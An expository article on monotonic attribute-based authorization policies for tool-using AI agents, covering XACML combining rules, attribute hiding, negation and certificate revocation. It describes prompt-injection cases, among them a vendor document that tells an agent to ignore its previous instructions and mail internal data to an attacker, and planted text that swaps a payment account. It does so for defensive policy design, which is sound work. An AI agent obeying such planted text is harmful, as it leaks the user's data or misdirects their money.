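# Monotonic attribute-based authorization for tool-using AI agents: can untrusted context revoke a permission?

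## Attribute-based authorization, tool-using agents and the meanings of "monotonic"

Attribute-based access control is a method for deciding whether someone may perform an action on a computer system by testing facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Each fact is an attribute, a name with a value, such as role=employee or source=untrusted. A policy is a set of rules that test attributes. The method suits open networks. As Crampton and Morisset point out in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012), these networks may have no central service that can identify every user, so decisions have to rest on what is known about a user instead.

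Designers now apply attribute-based authorization to AI agents, programs in which a large language model reads material, plans, and calls tools such as a file reader or a mail client on a user's behalf. An agent starts having read only its instructions, but ten minutes later it may have read a contract, three web pages and an email from a stranger. The question is whether that new material should be able to take away a permission the agent had at the start. Under a monotonic policy it cannot, because adding attributes to a request never makes the decision worse for the requester.

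### From request to decision

Most of the vocabulary comes from XACML, a policy language maintained by the industry consortium OASIS. In *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an enforcement point guards the resource. When someone tries to use it, the enforcement point sends a request, consisting of the relevant attributes, to a decision point. The decision point evaluates the request against the policy and returns a decision, which the enforcement point carries out. Other components, such as a staff directory, can supply attribute values that the requester did not send.

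A rule in XACML 3.0 has a target, a condition and an effect. The target is a simple match that settles whether the rule is relevant at all, for example action=send. The condition is a logical expression over attributes. If both hold, the rule yields its effect, which is either permit or deny. (Later drafts from the same committee drop the target from individual rules and keep it on whole policies. The newest, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the decision model and frees it from XML.)

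Several rules may apply to one request and disagree, so a policy also specifies a combining algorithm. Under deny-overrides, one applicable denial outweighs every permit. Permit-overrides does the reverse, and first-applicable uses the result of the first applicable rule in the list.

The decision point can return four results. Permit and deny are final. "Not applicable" means no policy covers the request. "Indeterminate" means the decision point could not finish the evaluation, perhaps because an attribute was missing or a network connection failed. The last two are inconclusive, and logicians often write both as ⊥. The 2024 OASIS draft of XACML 4.0 does not define what a basic enforcement point does with an inconclusive decision. A cautious designer makes it refuse the request, and the examples below assume this behavior.

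### Tool calls and prompt injection

A language model cannot send an email by itself. It produces structured text that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding program runs the tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that authorization should be decided before the program runs the tool, because a broad credential granted at the start of a session does not establish whether a particular call should be allowed. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, built a system that works this way. A small client inside the agent intercepts each tool call and forwards it to a central server. Policies on the server can check the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments, the target address and the session history. The server returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or send it for review, and the client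 enforces that decision. In XACML's terms, the client is the enforcement point and the server is the decision point.

Attributes can come from a language model as well as from a log or a directory. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model infers five attributes for each call, including whether the action is risky and whether the arguments fit the user's goal. The system then applies a fixed list of rules to reach a decision.

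What sets agents apart from most earlier requesters is that the stock of relevant facts keeps growing. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, write the agent's working loop in a form that makes this plain. Let hₜ be the context at step t: the user's request together with all earlier tool calls and their results. The model reads hₜ and proposes some calls. A trusted controller lets a subset Eₜ of them through, the tools return observations Oₜ, and the program appends both:

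hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ∥ (Eₜ, Oₜ)

where ∥ means "followed by". Some agents compress old context to save space, but a log kept outside the model of what it has read still only grows. Nor can the agent put off its reading until someone has settled the permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, and that an agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after looking at intermediate results.

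Some of those observations contain text written by an outsider, which makes prompt injection possible. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the attacker chooses a text pₜ and gets it inserted into the observation Oₜ before the model receives it. The injection occurs when the model treats this text, which was supposed to be data, as a reason to change its next tool calls or their arguments. The change can be small. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the planted text might substitute a different account number, so that the agent calls the expected payment tool but pays the wrong person.

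The attacker needs no password, since the agent already holds the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who has none. On the defender's side, Zhou and Zhang hold that a document the agent retrieves may supply facts for a decision, but that this does not give it the authority to approve anything.

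### The running example

An example adapted from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, will serve throughout. An employee asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document comes from outside the company, and it may contain a planted instruction; in the original version, the text tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send internal data to an attacker's address. During the same session the agent also opens a confidential internal file. It then calls the email tool, and the decision point applies two rules under deny-overrides:

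- Rule A permits sending if role=employee.
- Rule B denies sending if the context holds both source=untrusted and data=secret.

The attribute source=untrusted is a taint label, which records that the context contains material from a given kind of source. If an attribute is absent from the request, the decision point treats the corresponding test as false. Datalog, the logical rule language in which Palumbo and colleagues write their policies, follows the same convention.

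| Attributes in the request | Rule A | Rule B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | does not apply | does not apply | not applicable |
| role=employee | permit | does not apply | permit |
| role=employee, source=untrusted | permit | does not apply | permit |
| role=employee, data=secret | permit | does not apply | permit |
| role=employee, source=untrusted, data=secret | permit | deny | deny |

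The agent loses no permissions if it reads only the vendor's document or only the secret file. Once it has read both, in either order, it loses the permission to send. Rule B removes that permission because the outsider's text could now cause the agent to send secret data outside the company.

The original policy is more fine-grained than this version. Palumbo and colleagues record which earlier events may have influenced each action, and their policy denies an email only if it goes to an external recipient and depends on both kinds of material. Rule B checks the whole context, so it also blocks a harmless summary addressed to the employee who asked for it.

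### A formal definition

Crampton and Morisset treat a request as a set of name-value pairs, so that a request with more information is simply a larger set. Write P(q) for the decision that policy P gives on request q. The policy is monotonic if, for all requests q and q′,

q ⊆ q′ implies P(q) ≤ P(q′)

where ≤ ranks decisions by how good they are for the requester. The running example fails this test. Let q be {role=employee, source=untrusted} and let q′ add data=secret. Then P(q) is permit and P(q′) is deny, and no sensible ranking puts deny level with permit or above it. A requester who could keep data=secret out of the request would get the email through, a trick known as attribute hiding, which *PTaCL* (2011) presents as a danger for any attribute-based system.

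The definition covers only the addition of facts. If a manager withdraws an approval while a message waits in a queue, the attribute approval=valid disappears, and the later request no longer contains all the attributes of the earlier one. A monotonic policy may then refuse the message. Monotonicity rules out revocation by new information, so no permission can be revoked in a session where facts only accumulate.

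Whether a policy is monotonic depends on how ≤ ranks the decisions, and the literature uses different orderings. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) ranks permit above every refusal, whether a denial, an error or "not applicable", and ranks all refusals equally. We call this the grant ordering. Crampton and Morisset place only the inconclusive decision ⊥ at the bottom, with permit and deny both above it and neither above the other. We call this the information ordering, since a decision moves up only by becoming definite. They also mention a linear ordering, deny < ⊥ < permit, without developing it. The table shows how a monotonic policy's decision may change under each ordering when a request gains an attribute.

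| Change in the decision | Grant ordering | Information ordering | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| permit to deny | no | no | no |
| permit to inconclusive | no | no | no |
| deny to permit | yes | no | yes |
| deny to inconclusive | yes | no | yes |
| inconclusive to permit | yes | yes | yes |
| inconclusive to deny | yes | yes | no |

Under all three orderings a permit stays a permit, but they treat denials differently. Under the grant ordering a denial can become a permit, so an agent whose email the decision point has refused may still send it once the user supplies an approval. Under the information ordering no final decision can change, so a denial stands however many approvals arrive later. Monotonicity on the ladder is stronger than monotonicity under the grant ordering, but Crampton and Morisset are not quite right to call it stronger than their own property, which uses the information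 ordering. The ladder lets a denial become a permit, which the information ordering forbids, and it forbids an inconclusive result from becoming a denial, which the information ordering allows.

A claim that a policy is monotonic means little unless its author names the ordering and says where the default denial is applied. Suppose a policy consists of Rule A and a fallback that denies whatever Rule A does not permit. The policy denies an empty request, and adding role=employee changes the decision to permit, so the policy is monotonic under the grant ordering but not under the information ordering. If the fallback is moved to the enforcement point, the decision point returns "not applicable" for the empty request and the enforcement point denies it. The user sees the same result, but the policy is now monotonic under both orderings.

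### Three uses of the word

"Monotonic" also has other meanings in this field. The definition above concerns adding attributes to a request while the policy stays fixed. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call that property safety, and they call a way of combining rules monotonic if adding a rule can never turn a grant into a refusal. Suppose the company's policy has only Rule A, and it permits a request with all three attributes. After an administrator adds Rule B, the policy denies the same request, even though there is no new information about the agent.

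A policy language can have one of these properties without the other. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that a policy language built on first-order logic is safe when requests gain facts but not monotonic when policies gain rules. In their counterexample, a policy lets students read a log, and adding a rule that forbids students to read it changes the decision from permit to error. The core of XACML has neither property.

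A further group of authors means by "monotonic" that permissions only ever shrink. They may shrink over time. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give each agent session a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its data and t is a level of trust. When the agent takes in a value labelled (R′, t′), the session's label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

so that the set of recipients can lose members but never gain any, and trust can fall but never rise. They call this monotone descent. In the running example, the vendor's document would lower t, and the secret file would cut R down to the staff who are allowed to see it.

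Permissions may also shrink when one agent delegates part of a task to another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) defines delegation as "authority-monotone" only when the child cannot exceed its parent's permissions, scope, budget or period of validity. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that no agent in a chain of delegation can end up with more than the original grant contained, provided that every step only narrows the grant and a trusted component checks the credential at each step.

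Shrinking over a session runs in the opposite direction to monotonicity in attributes. Fix role=employee at login, so that only facts about what the agent has read can enter the request afterwards. Then permissions that only shrink obey the rule

q ⊆ q′ implies P(q′) ≤ P(q)

with the decisions the other way round. Rule B satisfies this and violates the earlier definition. One engineer can thus call a system monotonic because it never revokes a permission, and another can call a system monotonic because revoking is all it does. The main subject in what follows is the effect of more attributes in a request, and "monotonic" on its own refers to that.

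There are four positions on what should happen to an agent's permissions as its context fills with untrusted text. Supporters of monotonic policies hold that extra information should never remove a permission, so that nobody can gain by hiding a fact. Supporters of non-monotonic policies reply that some permissions have to end when the agent learns certain things, as the permission to send does under Rule B. A third group, including Kravchenko and colleagues, lets untrusted context remove permissions but never add them. The fourth position is that a trusted party should fix a permission ceiling before the agent reads anything untrusted. Li and colleagues come close to this position. In their design, an isolated model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls without seeing outside content, but a separate reviewer may extend the list later.

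## How deny rules and negated conditions make a policy non-monotonic

Three requests from the running example, each containing everything in the one before it, isolate the step at which the agent loses its permission to send:

q₁ = {role=employee}

q₂ = {role=employee, source=untrusted}

q₃ = {role=employee, source=untrusted, data=secret}

The decisions run permit, permit, deny. Rule A permits all three requests, and Rule B applies only to q₃.

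In reverse, the sequence is an example of attribute hiding, a weakness that can arise even when the requester is honest. Suppose the tool that opens the confidential file fails to label its output. The decision point then evaluates q₂ instead of the true request, q₃, and the email goes out. A check for forged attributes would not catch the error, because every attribute in q₂ is true and the problem is a missing attribute.

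### Hiding one employer, or both

*PTaCL* illustrates the weakness with people who work for two rival companies. Company A lets its employees read its confidential documents, unless they also work for its direct competitor B. Anyone may read the documents that are not confidential. Four requests test the policy:

| Request | Attributes | Intended decision |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | employer=A, confidential=true | permit |
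| r₂ | employer=A, employer=B, confidential=true | deny |
| r₃ | confidential=false | permit |
| r₄ | confidential=true | anything but permit |

Someone who works for both companies should send r₂. If she leaves out employer=B, her request becomes r₁ and the denial becomes a permit. *PTaCL* calls this partial attribute hiding, because she withholds one value of an attribute and supplies another. She could also withhold both employers, which produces r₄.

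The decision point can detect only one of the two tricks. In *PTaCL*, the test employer=B is true if the request contains that pair, false if the request names only other employers, and ⊥ if it names no employer. On r₄ the outcome is ⊥, so the decision point can detect that something is missing and can refuse. On r₁ the outcome is false, and the request is identical to that of an honest employee who works only for A, so no policy can distinguish the two people.

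The defence against partial hiding therefore has to come from outside the policy. One option in *PTaCL* is to assume that the server that supplies the attributes returns either every value of an attribute or none. *PTaCL* concedes that this assumption may not hold where designers have little control over the servers. An agent's record of its sources has the same weakness. If the agent has read a company wiki and a stranger's email, its request should contain both source=internal and source=untrusted. If the second label is lost, the request still looks complete because it contains a source value.

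### The row that turns ⊥ into a permit

Hiding an attribute changes the result of a deny rule from deny to ⊥. Whether the request is then permitted depends on how the combining algorithm treats ⊥. Crampton and Morisset compare XACML's deny-overrides with a stricter operator from three-valued logic. In the table's XACML column, ⊥ means "not applicable".

| Results of two rules | XACML's deny-overrides | Strict version |
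|---|---|---|
| permit and permit | permit | permit |
| permit and deny | deny | deny |
| permit and ⊥ | permit | ⊥ |
| deny and ⊥ | deny | deny |
| ⊥ and ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The columns differ only in the row where Rule A is permit and Rule B is ⊥, and that difference makes XACML's version non-monotonic. As the agent reads, Rule B changes from ⊥ to deny while Rule A stays at permit. The combined decision then changes from permit to deny in XACML's version, but from ⊥ to deny in the strict version, which the information ordering allows.

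There is a catch, which shows up as soon as one puts the strict operator into the running example. In Crampton and Morisset's model a rule whose condition fails returns ⊥, so Rule B can return deny or ⊥ but never permit. Combined strictly with Rule A, it leaves every email at deny or ⊥. The policy is monotonic and useless. To get any email through, the author has to rewrite Rule B as a test that can succeed:

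role=employee and not (source=untrusted and data=secret)

Here a test on a missing attribute evaluates to ⊥, and so does its negation. The requests q₁, q₂ and q₃ now give ⊥, ⊥ and deny. Adding data=public to q₁ gives a permit, because the bracketed condition is then false whatever the source, and adding source=untrusted afterwards does not change the result. The agent has to establish that its data is harmless before it may send anything. Crampton and Morisset acknowledge that their model returns ⊥ more often than XACML does, and that the enforcement point must then either ask for more attributes or refuse the request.

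The guarantee also holds only if each request carries at most one value per attribute. If a request could carry both data=public and data=secret, adding the second value would make the test data=secret true and turn the permit into a denial. Partial hiding is the same change in reverse, since withholding data=secret would turn the denial back into a permit.

### Two kinds of "not"

Negated conditions make a policy non-monotonic for the same reason. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi distinguish two readings of "not", using a university policy under which anyone who is not a faculty member may enrol in courses. In their example, a student's enrolment request lists her as a student but does not include whether she is also on the faculty. Under the implicit reading, any attribute missing from the request counts as false, so she may enrol. Under the explicit reading, the rule applies only if the request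 specifies that she is not on the faculty.

The implicit reading gives the right answer here only if somebody has checked the staff list. If nobody has, a faculty member who is also a student can enrol, and she loses the permission once the missing fact is added. The explicit reading grants nothing until that fact is supplied, and no later fact can then overturn the result. Requests may have to list many things that are not true, but the system can detect when information is missing and fetch only that.

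According to Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, if a policy language is monotonic in attributes, the component that builds requests only has to ensure that every fact in them is true. In other languages, it must also ensure that the requests are complete.

Implicit negation combines two operations, which Crampton and Morisset write separately. One replaces ⊥ with false and leaves the other values unchanged, and the other swaps true and false.

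| Test p | Explicit "not p" | p with ⊥ read as false | Implicit "not p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | false | true |

Only the last column turns missing information into a success. *PTaCL* proves that swapping permit and deny and turning ⊥ into deny are dangerous only together. If policies' rules test attributes without negation and their results are combined with the strict operator, adding either operation alone does not let anyone gain a permit by hiding attributes. XACML's deny-overrides falls outside the theorem because building it from these parts takes both operations. The row "permit and ⊥ gives permit" is thus another form of implicit negation, because it treats the failure to find a reason to deny as proof that none exists.

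### Which attributes help and which hurt

Not every deny rule or negation breaks monotonicity. Suppose the company adds Rule C, which denies sending if the request does not contain approval=valid. Rule C is a deny rule with an implicit negation, but Rules A and C alone deny an employee without an approval and permit an employee with one, so adding the approval can only help.

A short derivation shows when this happens. Assume that each test is either true or false, that a missing attribute makes its test false, and that the rules combine under deny-overrides. Let G₁, …, Gₘ be the conditions of the permit rules and D₁, …, Dₙ the conditions of the deny rules. The decision is permit exactly when the following holds:

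(G₁ or … or Gₘ) and not (D₁ or … or Dₙ)

Adding an attribute p to a permitted request can remove the permit only if every permit condition that held becomes false or some deny condition becomes true. Adding p can make a permit condition false only if p occurs under a negation in that condition, and it can make a deny condition true only if p occurs there without a negation.

| Rule | What adding p can do | Kind of attribute |
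|---|---|---|
| permit if p | switch a permit on | granting |
| deny if not p | switch a denial off | granting |
| permit if not p | switch a permit off | restricting |
| deny if p | switch a denial on | restricting |

For longer conditions, one can count the negations around each occurrence of p and add one if it is in a deny rule. The occurrence is granting if the total is even and restricting if it is odd. In Rule C, the total for approval=valid is two, so it is a granting attribute. In Rule B, the total is one for both source=untrusted and data=secret, so both are restricting, although neither triggers the denial without the other.

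An attribute that occurs with both signs is neither granting nor restricting. If contractors may send email but may not send secret data, then role=contractor appears in both a permit rule and a deny rule. Adding it to an empty request produces a permit, but adding it to a request from an employee who holds secret data can remove one.

A policy is monotonic under the grant ordering if every occurrence of every attribute is granting. It can also be monotonic with a restricting occurrence, if that occurrence has no effect. For example, in a policy that contains Rule B but no permit rule for email, the label data=secret revokes no permission, because the policy never permits email.

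The sign rule applies to the grant ordering. To be monotonic under the information ordering as well, Rule C would have to return ⊥ until the request specifies whether there is an approval.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi remark that a language loses safety, their name for monotonicity in attributes, if its policies can test for implicit absence. This is true of languages, because an author can always use implicit negation to write "permit if not p". But a single policy that tests for implicit absence can still be monotonic, as Rule C shows.

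### The 2006 result on XACML

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that XACML lacks this property with a counterexample in Core XACML, a subset in which a rule consists of a target and an effect, with no separate condition. The subset can still express basic role-based access control, in which permissions attach to job roles. The counterexample is a policy for reading a log, with two rules under first-applicable, the first denying doctors and the second permitting everyone. A request that names only the log is permitted, but the same request is denied when role=doctor is added.

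Targets in Core XACML cannot contain a negation, so the deny rule alone makes this policy non-monotonic. The policy would give the same two decisions under deny-overrides as it does under first-applicable.

Their second proof uses the same policy but adds rules instead of attributes. A doctor has access under the permit rule alone and loses it once an administrator adds the deny rule. Crampton and Morisset later restated this second property as a different condition, that adding a rule never turns a permit or a denial into ⊥. Deny-overrides meets the restated condition because an added rule never makes a definite result inconclusive, but it fails the original definition, as the doctor's case shows.

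Tschantz and Krishnamurthi suggest removing deny rules to make a safe variant of XACML. This works in Core XACML because only permit rules with unnegated tests remain, so by the sign rule every occurrence is granting. It would not be enough in full XACML, where conditions may contain negations that a policy author can use to recreate deny rules.

### Replacing a deny rule with a negated condition

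A deny rule can easily be rewritten as a negated condition in a permit rule. Under deny-overrides, the two rules "permit if G" and "deny if D" permit exactly the same requests as the single rule "permit if G and not D", as long as missing attributes count as false. Rules A and B become one rule, which permits sending if role=employee and the context does not contain both untrusted and secret material. The minus that came from the deny effect now comes from the negation, so the restricting attributes still restrict and the policy is still non-monotonic.

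The versions can give different results when the company combines the policy with others. Suppose another department adds a rule that permits managers to send email. If Rule B is a deny rule, it also stops a manager's agent that has read both kinds of material. If the company has instead written Rule B into Rule A as a negated condition, the ban narrows only Rule A, and the manager's agent may send. Deny rules are useful in practice because, without them, a company that wants the ban to cover everyone has to repeat the negated condition in every permit rule, including those that other departments write later.

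A deny rule can only partly replace a negated condition. A rule "permit if not p" permits the same requests as "permit everything" combined with "deny if p". When p holds, however, the first returns "not applicable", which leaves the decision to other policies, while the second returns deny. Crampton and Morisset show that no XACML policy without conditions can return permit for a request and "not applicable" for the same request with one more attribute, because a target that matches the smaller request also matches the larger one. Deny rules in such a policy can still change the permit to a deny.

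### Missing attributes in the XACML 4.0 draft

XACML's treatment of missing attributes depends on a switch called MustBePresent, which the policy author can set for each attribute lookup. In the 4.0 draft from OASIS, the default is false, so looking up an absent attribute yields an empty collection of values. A test for data=secret then finds no match, Rule B becomes "not applicable", and deny-overrides skips it. An author who leaves the switch unset therefore gets implicit negation. This behavior has confused even the standard's editors. OASIS's *New Issue#83*, a message to the committee's mailing list, reported that the specification wrongly made every missing attribute lead to "indeterminate".

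If the author sets the switch to true, a missing attribute makes the rule indeterminate, and the draft records what the rule could have returned without the error. An indeterminate deny rule is marked D, and when deny-overrides combines it with a permit, the outcome is indeterminate. XACML therefore ignores only some inconclusive results. "Not applicable" follows the XACML column of the earlier table, while an indeterminate deny rule follows the strict column.

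How much the switch helps depends on the combining algorithm. The table shows the final decision for each possible result of Rule B when Rule A permits the email.

| Combining algorithm | Rule B not applicable | Rule B indeterminate | Rule B denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | permit | indeterminate | deny |
| permit-overrides | permit | permit | permit |
| deny-unless-permit | permit | permit | permit |
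| permit-unless-deny | permit | permit | deny |

Under permit-overrides and deny-unless-permit, Rule B cannot remove the permission, so the policy is monotonic under the grant ordering and the company's ban has no effect. Permit-unless-deny is the worst choice for this policy. It enforces the ban when the labels arrive, but it treats an error as a permit, so an agent whose label is missing may send even when the switch is set to true.

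The switch also does not prevent partial hiding. Under the draft, an attribute is present if the request contains at least one value for it, so an agent that reports source=internal and omits source=untrusted passes the check.

The OASIS draft warns about what it calls negative rules in a non-binding appendix. Its first example permits access unless the requester is a credit risk. If the decision point does not know about the bad credit, because the requester has hidden it with privacy controls or a server is down, the requester gets in. According to the draft, some authorities advise against negative rules altogether, but the committee kept them because they can be very efficient. In a second example, a department bars secretaries from changing source code and then merges with another department, where people in the same job are called administrative assistants. The old rule does not cover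 them. A rule that denies source=web would miss a new email tool in the same way.

The draft favors avoiding negation where administrators control the attributes. Its example is a firm that wants all vice presidents to see unpublished financial data except Joe, who holds the title only ceremonially and talks too much. The firm can define vice presidents and ceremonial vice presidents as separate groups and grant access only to the first. Similarly, the email agent's policy could permit sending if data=public instead of denying it if data=secret, so that it has only granting attributes. But Joe's title is stable, whereas the agent may open a secret file at any moment. The permission to send still ends when the agent reads the file, but now the component that maintains the labels must end it by removing data=public.

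## The case for monotonic policies: extra information never costs a permission

Supporters of monotonic policies argue that these policies require less of the component that builds requests. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi write that its requests need only "tell no lies" under a monotonic policy, but must also tell "the whole truth" under any other.

For an email agent, making sure that requests include every relevant attribute is much harder than keeping false ones out. A company has to protect attributes such as role=employee from forgery, for example by having the staff directory sign them. But the requests are complete only if every tool the agent calls labels its output correctly and the agent keeps every label when it compresses its context.

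Tschantz and Krishnamurthi point out that information is hard to retract once released, so an incomplete request should lead to access only if the complete request would have.

With that guarantee, a decision point can work from partial information. It starts with the attributes at hand, asks for more if the result is inconclusive, and stops at the first permit, because no further attribute can overturn it. A requester may keep facts private but gains no extra access by doing so, and a stranger cannot take away an agent's permission by planting text in a document. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, gets a similar benefit when policies gain rules. A property an administrator has verified still holds after the policy grows, assuming nobody ever retracts a rule.

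Tschantz and Krishnamurthi argue that whether a policy language should be monotonic depends partly on how much its designers trust the program that builds the requests.

### A language with only monotonic policies

Crampton and Morisset designed ABAC_M, a policy language that can express only monotonic policies. Its basic tests are the three-valued tests from the rival employers example. True also means permit and false also means deny, so the same five operators combine both tests and decisions.

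| Operator | When the result is definite | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| not p | p is definite; permit and deny change places | ⊥ |
| p and q | deny if either denies, permit if both permit | ⊥ |
| p or q | permit if either permits, deny if both deny | ⊥ |
| p ⋈ q (unanimity) | p and q are both permit or both deny | ⊥ |
| p ? q | p is true and q is definite; the result is q | ⊥ |

The last operator plays the part of an XACML rule, with p as the target and q as the rest of the rule.

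An operator preserves the information ordering if it returns a definite result only when the inputs still at ⊥ can no longer affect it. "And", the strict operator compared earlier with XACML's deny-overrides, does this because one deny makes the result deny whatever the other input becomes, while one permit leaves the result at ⊥ if the other input is ⊥. "Or" works the same way with permit and deny exchanged. The other three operators, including the single-input "not", return a definite result only when every input is definite. Since the basic tests and all five operators preserve the ordering, so does any policy built from them.

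Crampton and Morisset also prove the converse, that ABAC_M can express every monotonic policy. Their proof lists all possible requests and relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Blamey about which three-valued operators one can build from the first four in the table. A more direct construction also works:

1. Take the smallest requests that the policy permits. For each, write a test that requires all its attributes, and join these tests with "or". Call the result G.
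2. Do the same for the smallest requests that the policy denies, and call the result H.
3. The policy is G ⋈ not H.

Suppose the policy permits a request. Then G is true. Each of the smallest denied requests must conflict with this request on the value of some attribute, since otherwise someone could merge the two into a request that the policy had to both permit and deny. H is therefore false, and the unanimity operator returns permit. The same reasoning covers denials, and every remaining request gives ⊥. (A policy that never denies anything can be written as G ? G.)

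The theorem has a small gap because ABAC_M cannot express the policy that permits everything or the policy that denies everything, although both are monotonic. On an empty request, every test returns ⊥, and all five operators return ⊥ when their inputs are all ⊥, so every ABAC_M policy returns ⊥. Adding permit and deny as constants closes the gap.

### What a monotonic language has to leave out

ABAC_M cannot express Rule B, at least in the form that lets the agent send until it has read both kinds of material. A better choice of operators would not change this. Crampton and Morisset call a model complete if it can express every possible assignment of decisions to requests, and they prove that a model with more than one decision can be both complete and monotonic only if no request counts as containing more than another.

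A complete model can express a policy that permits a request q but denies a request q′ containing everything in q and something more. Such a policy is not monotonic. In the running example, q could be the agent's request when it has read only the vendor's document, and q′ its request after it has also read the secret file.

An access matrix, a table that lists which user may perform which action on which file, avoids the conflict. Each request is a single combination of user, file and action, and no combination contains another. The matrix is therefore both complete and trivially monotonic, but it cannot record what an agent has learned.

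Crampton and Morisset offer a second model, ABAC_C, with an operator that turns ⊥ into deny. ABAC_C can express every policy but loses the guarantee against attribute hiding. They leave the choice between the two models to the designer.

The other drawback of ABAC_M is that the strict version of Rule B produces extra inconclusive decisions, each of which means a refusal or a wait for another attribute. If the missing attribute is a file's label, the enforcement point can get it from the file tool. But no tool can guarantee that an agent will never read a web page later in the session.

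### When a context has several sources

The theorem about ABAC_M assumes that each attribute has only one value, but an agent's context soon violates this assumption. After the agent reads the user's instructions and then a web page, its request contains both source=user and source=web.

The table applies Crampton and Morisset's counterexample to a rule that permits an action if the source is not the web. The last column shows the same rule in a four-valued version they propose as a repair.

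| Sources in the request | Test source=web | Rule "not source=web" | Same rule with four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| user | false | permit | permit |
| user and web | true | deny | conflict |

The fourth value, written ⊤, means that the request contains both a matching and a non-matching value. In the new ordering, ⊥ is at the bottom, permit and deny are in the middle, and ⊤ is at the top. An operator returns ⊤ whenever one of its inputs is ⊤. Policies built from the old operators are then monotonic even when an attribute has several values, because a change from permit to ⊤ is a move up the ordering.

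This restores the mathematical property but doesn't guarantee that a requester keeps its permissions when it gains information. An enforcement point can only run a tool call or refuse it. If it refuses whenever the decision is ⊤, the agent loses its permission when it reads the web page, just as it did with three values. If it runs the call, an agent can gain permissions by mixing its sources. For example, if a policy permits an action only if source=internal, an agent that has read only a stranger's web page is denied. It could then open one internal page, which turns the denial into ⊤, and go ahead.

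Crampton and Morisset also define two operators that resolve a conflict, one to permit and the other to deny, but neither preserves the new ordering. For instance, resolving ⊤ to deny makes the agent's decision change from permit to deny again. They no longer have a proof that the language can express every monotonic policy, and leave the question open.

Giving each kind of source its own attribute, such as read_web with the values yes and no, does not solve the problem. Each attribute then has one value at a time, but "no" may be true only temporarily. When the agent opens a web page, "yes" replaces "no", so the new request does not contain the old one and monotonicity gives no protection. A "no" stays true only if it includes a time, as in "at step 4, the agent had not yet read the web".

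### Revocation without negation

Security engineers met the same difficulty with certificates. A certificate is a signed statement, for example that a cryptographic key belongs to Alice or that she works for a certain company. It has an expiry date, but the issuer may need to cancel it earlier if Alice leaves the company or someone steals her key. Traditionally, the issuer publishes a revocation list at intervals, and anyone who receives a certificate is supposed to check that it is not on the list.

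Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, liken checking that a certificate has not been revoked to negation as failure, the logic programming rule that treats a statement as false if it cannot be proved. The conclusion "not revoked" is safe only with complete and current information about revocations, and a large network cannot deliver that information to everyone at once.

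In 1998, Rivest proposed in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* to build a certificate system from positive statements alone. Whoever relies on a certificate decides how recent it must be, and the holder fetches a newer one if necessary. The electronic lock on a sensitive room might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list could not provide. If the company dismisses Alice, it stops issuing her certificates and doesn't have to notify anyone of a revocation. For stolen keys, Rivest suggested bureaus that collect reports of theft. A bureau would give a key's holder a "certificate of health" stating that it had received no such report since the key was registered.

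Rivest also proposed that a certificate should be guaranteed for an initial period and then merely probable until it expires. Li and Feigenbaum object that in the probable period a certificate can still go from valid to invalid. They prefer to read every certificate as a record of what the issuer believed at a particular time: at time t₀, the issuer believed the statement to be true from t₁ to t₂. This stays true even if the issuer later has a change of mind. Someone who wants to rely on the certificate at time t then checks two conditions:

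t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ and f ≥ t − d

Here f is the latest time at which the issuer is known to have held the belief, and d is the maximum age the relying party accepts. A new confirmation moves f forward. If none arrives, the certificate eventually becomes too old to use. Lowering d reduces risk but requires more messages.

This reading does not work for revocation notices, which an issuer sends when something goes wrong. If a notice doesn't arrive, the recipient keeps accepting the revoked certificate. An agent's source=untrusted label has the same weakness when a tool sends it to the decision point as a warning.

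*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) describes an authorization language in which policies and credentials are signed assertions, such as a university's assertion that Alice is a student. The conditions of an assertion may not include negated facts, so any conclusion supported by a set of assertions is still supported when more are added.

Negation is allowed only in the final query that decides a request. For example, a bank manager may authorize a payment if the manager has not initiated it. Once the system records that the manager initiated the payment, this test fails, so the complete decision is non-monotonic. However, the negation is in one table of queries, where an auditor can find it. Assertions may also contain constraints on the state of the system, such as the current date or whether a file is marked confidential, so the guarantee about further assertions holds only while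 that state stays the same.

To revoke an assertion, its issuer makes a second assertion that names it. Before evaluating any query, SecPAL removes the revoked assertions:

remaining assertions = all assertions − revoked assertions

The logic contains no negation, but the subtraction is non-monotonic because each further revocation can only shrink what remains. If a revocation goes missing, the old permission stays in force. Becker and colleagues do not let anyone revoke a revocation, because that would bring back the ambiguities they avoided by keeping negation out of the assertions.

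Experience on the web favors short-lived positive statements, with reservations. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, explains that many programs query the issuer about a certificate's status and proceed if they get no response. An attacker who blocks the query can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted, which is attribute hiding carried out on the network. Chrome, the dominant browser, stopped making these queries in 2012 and relies on a heavily trimmed list of revocations.

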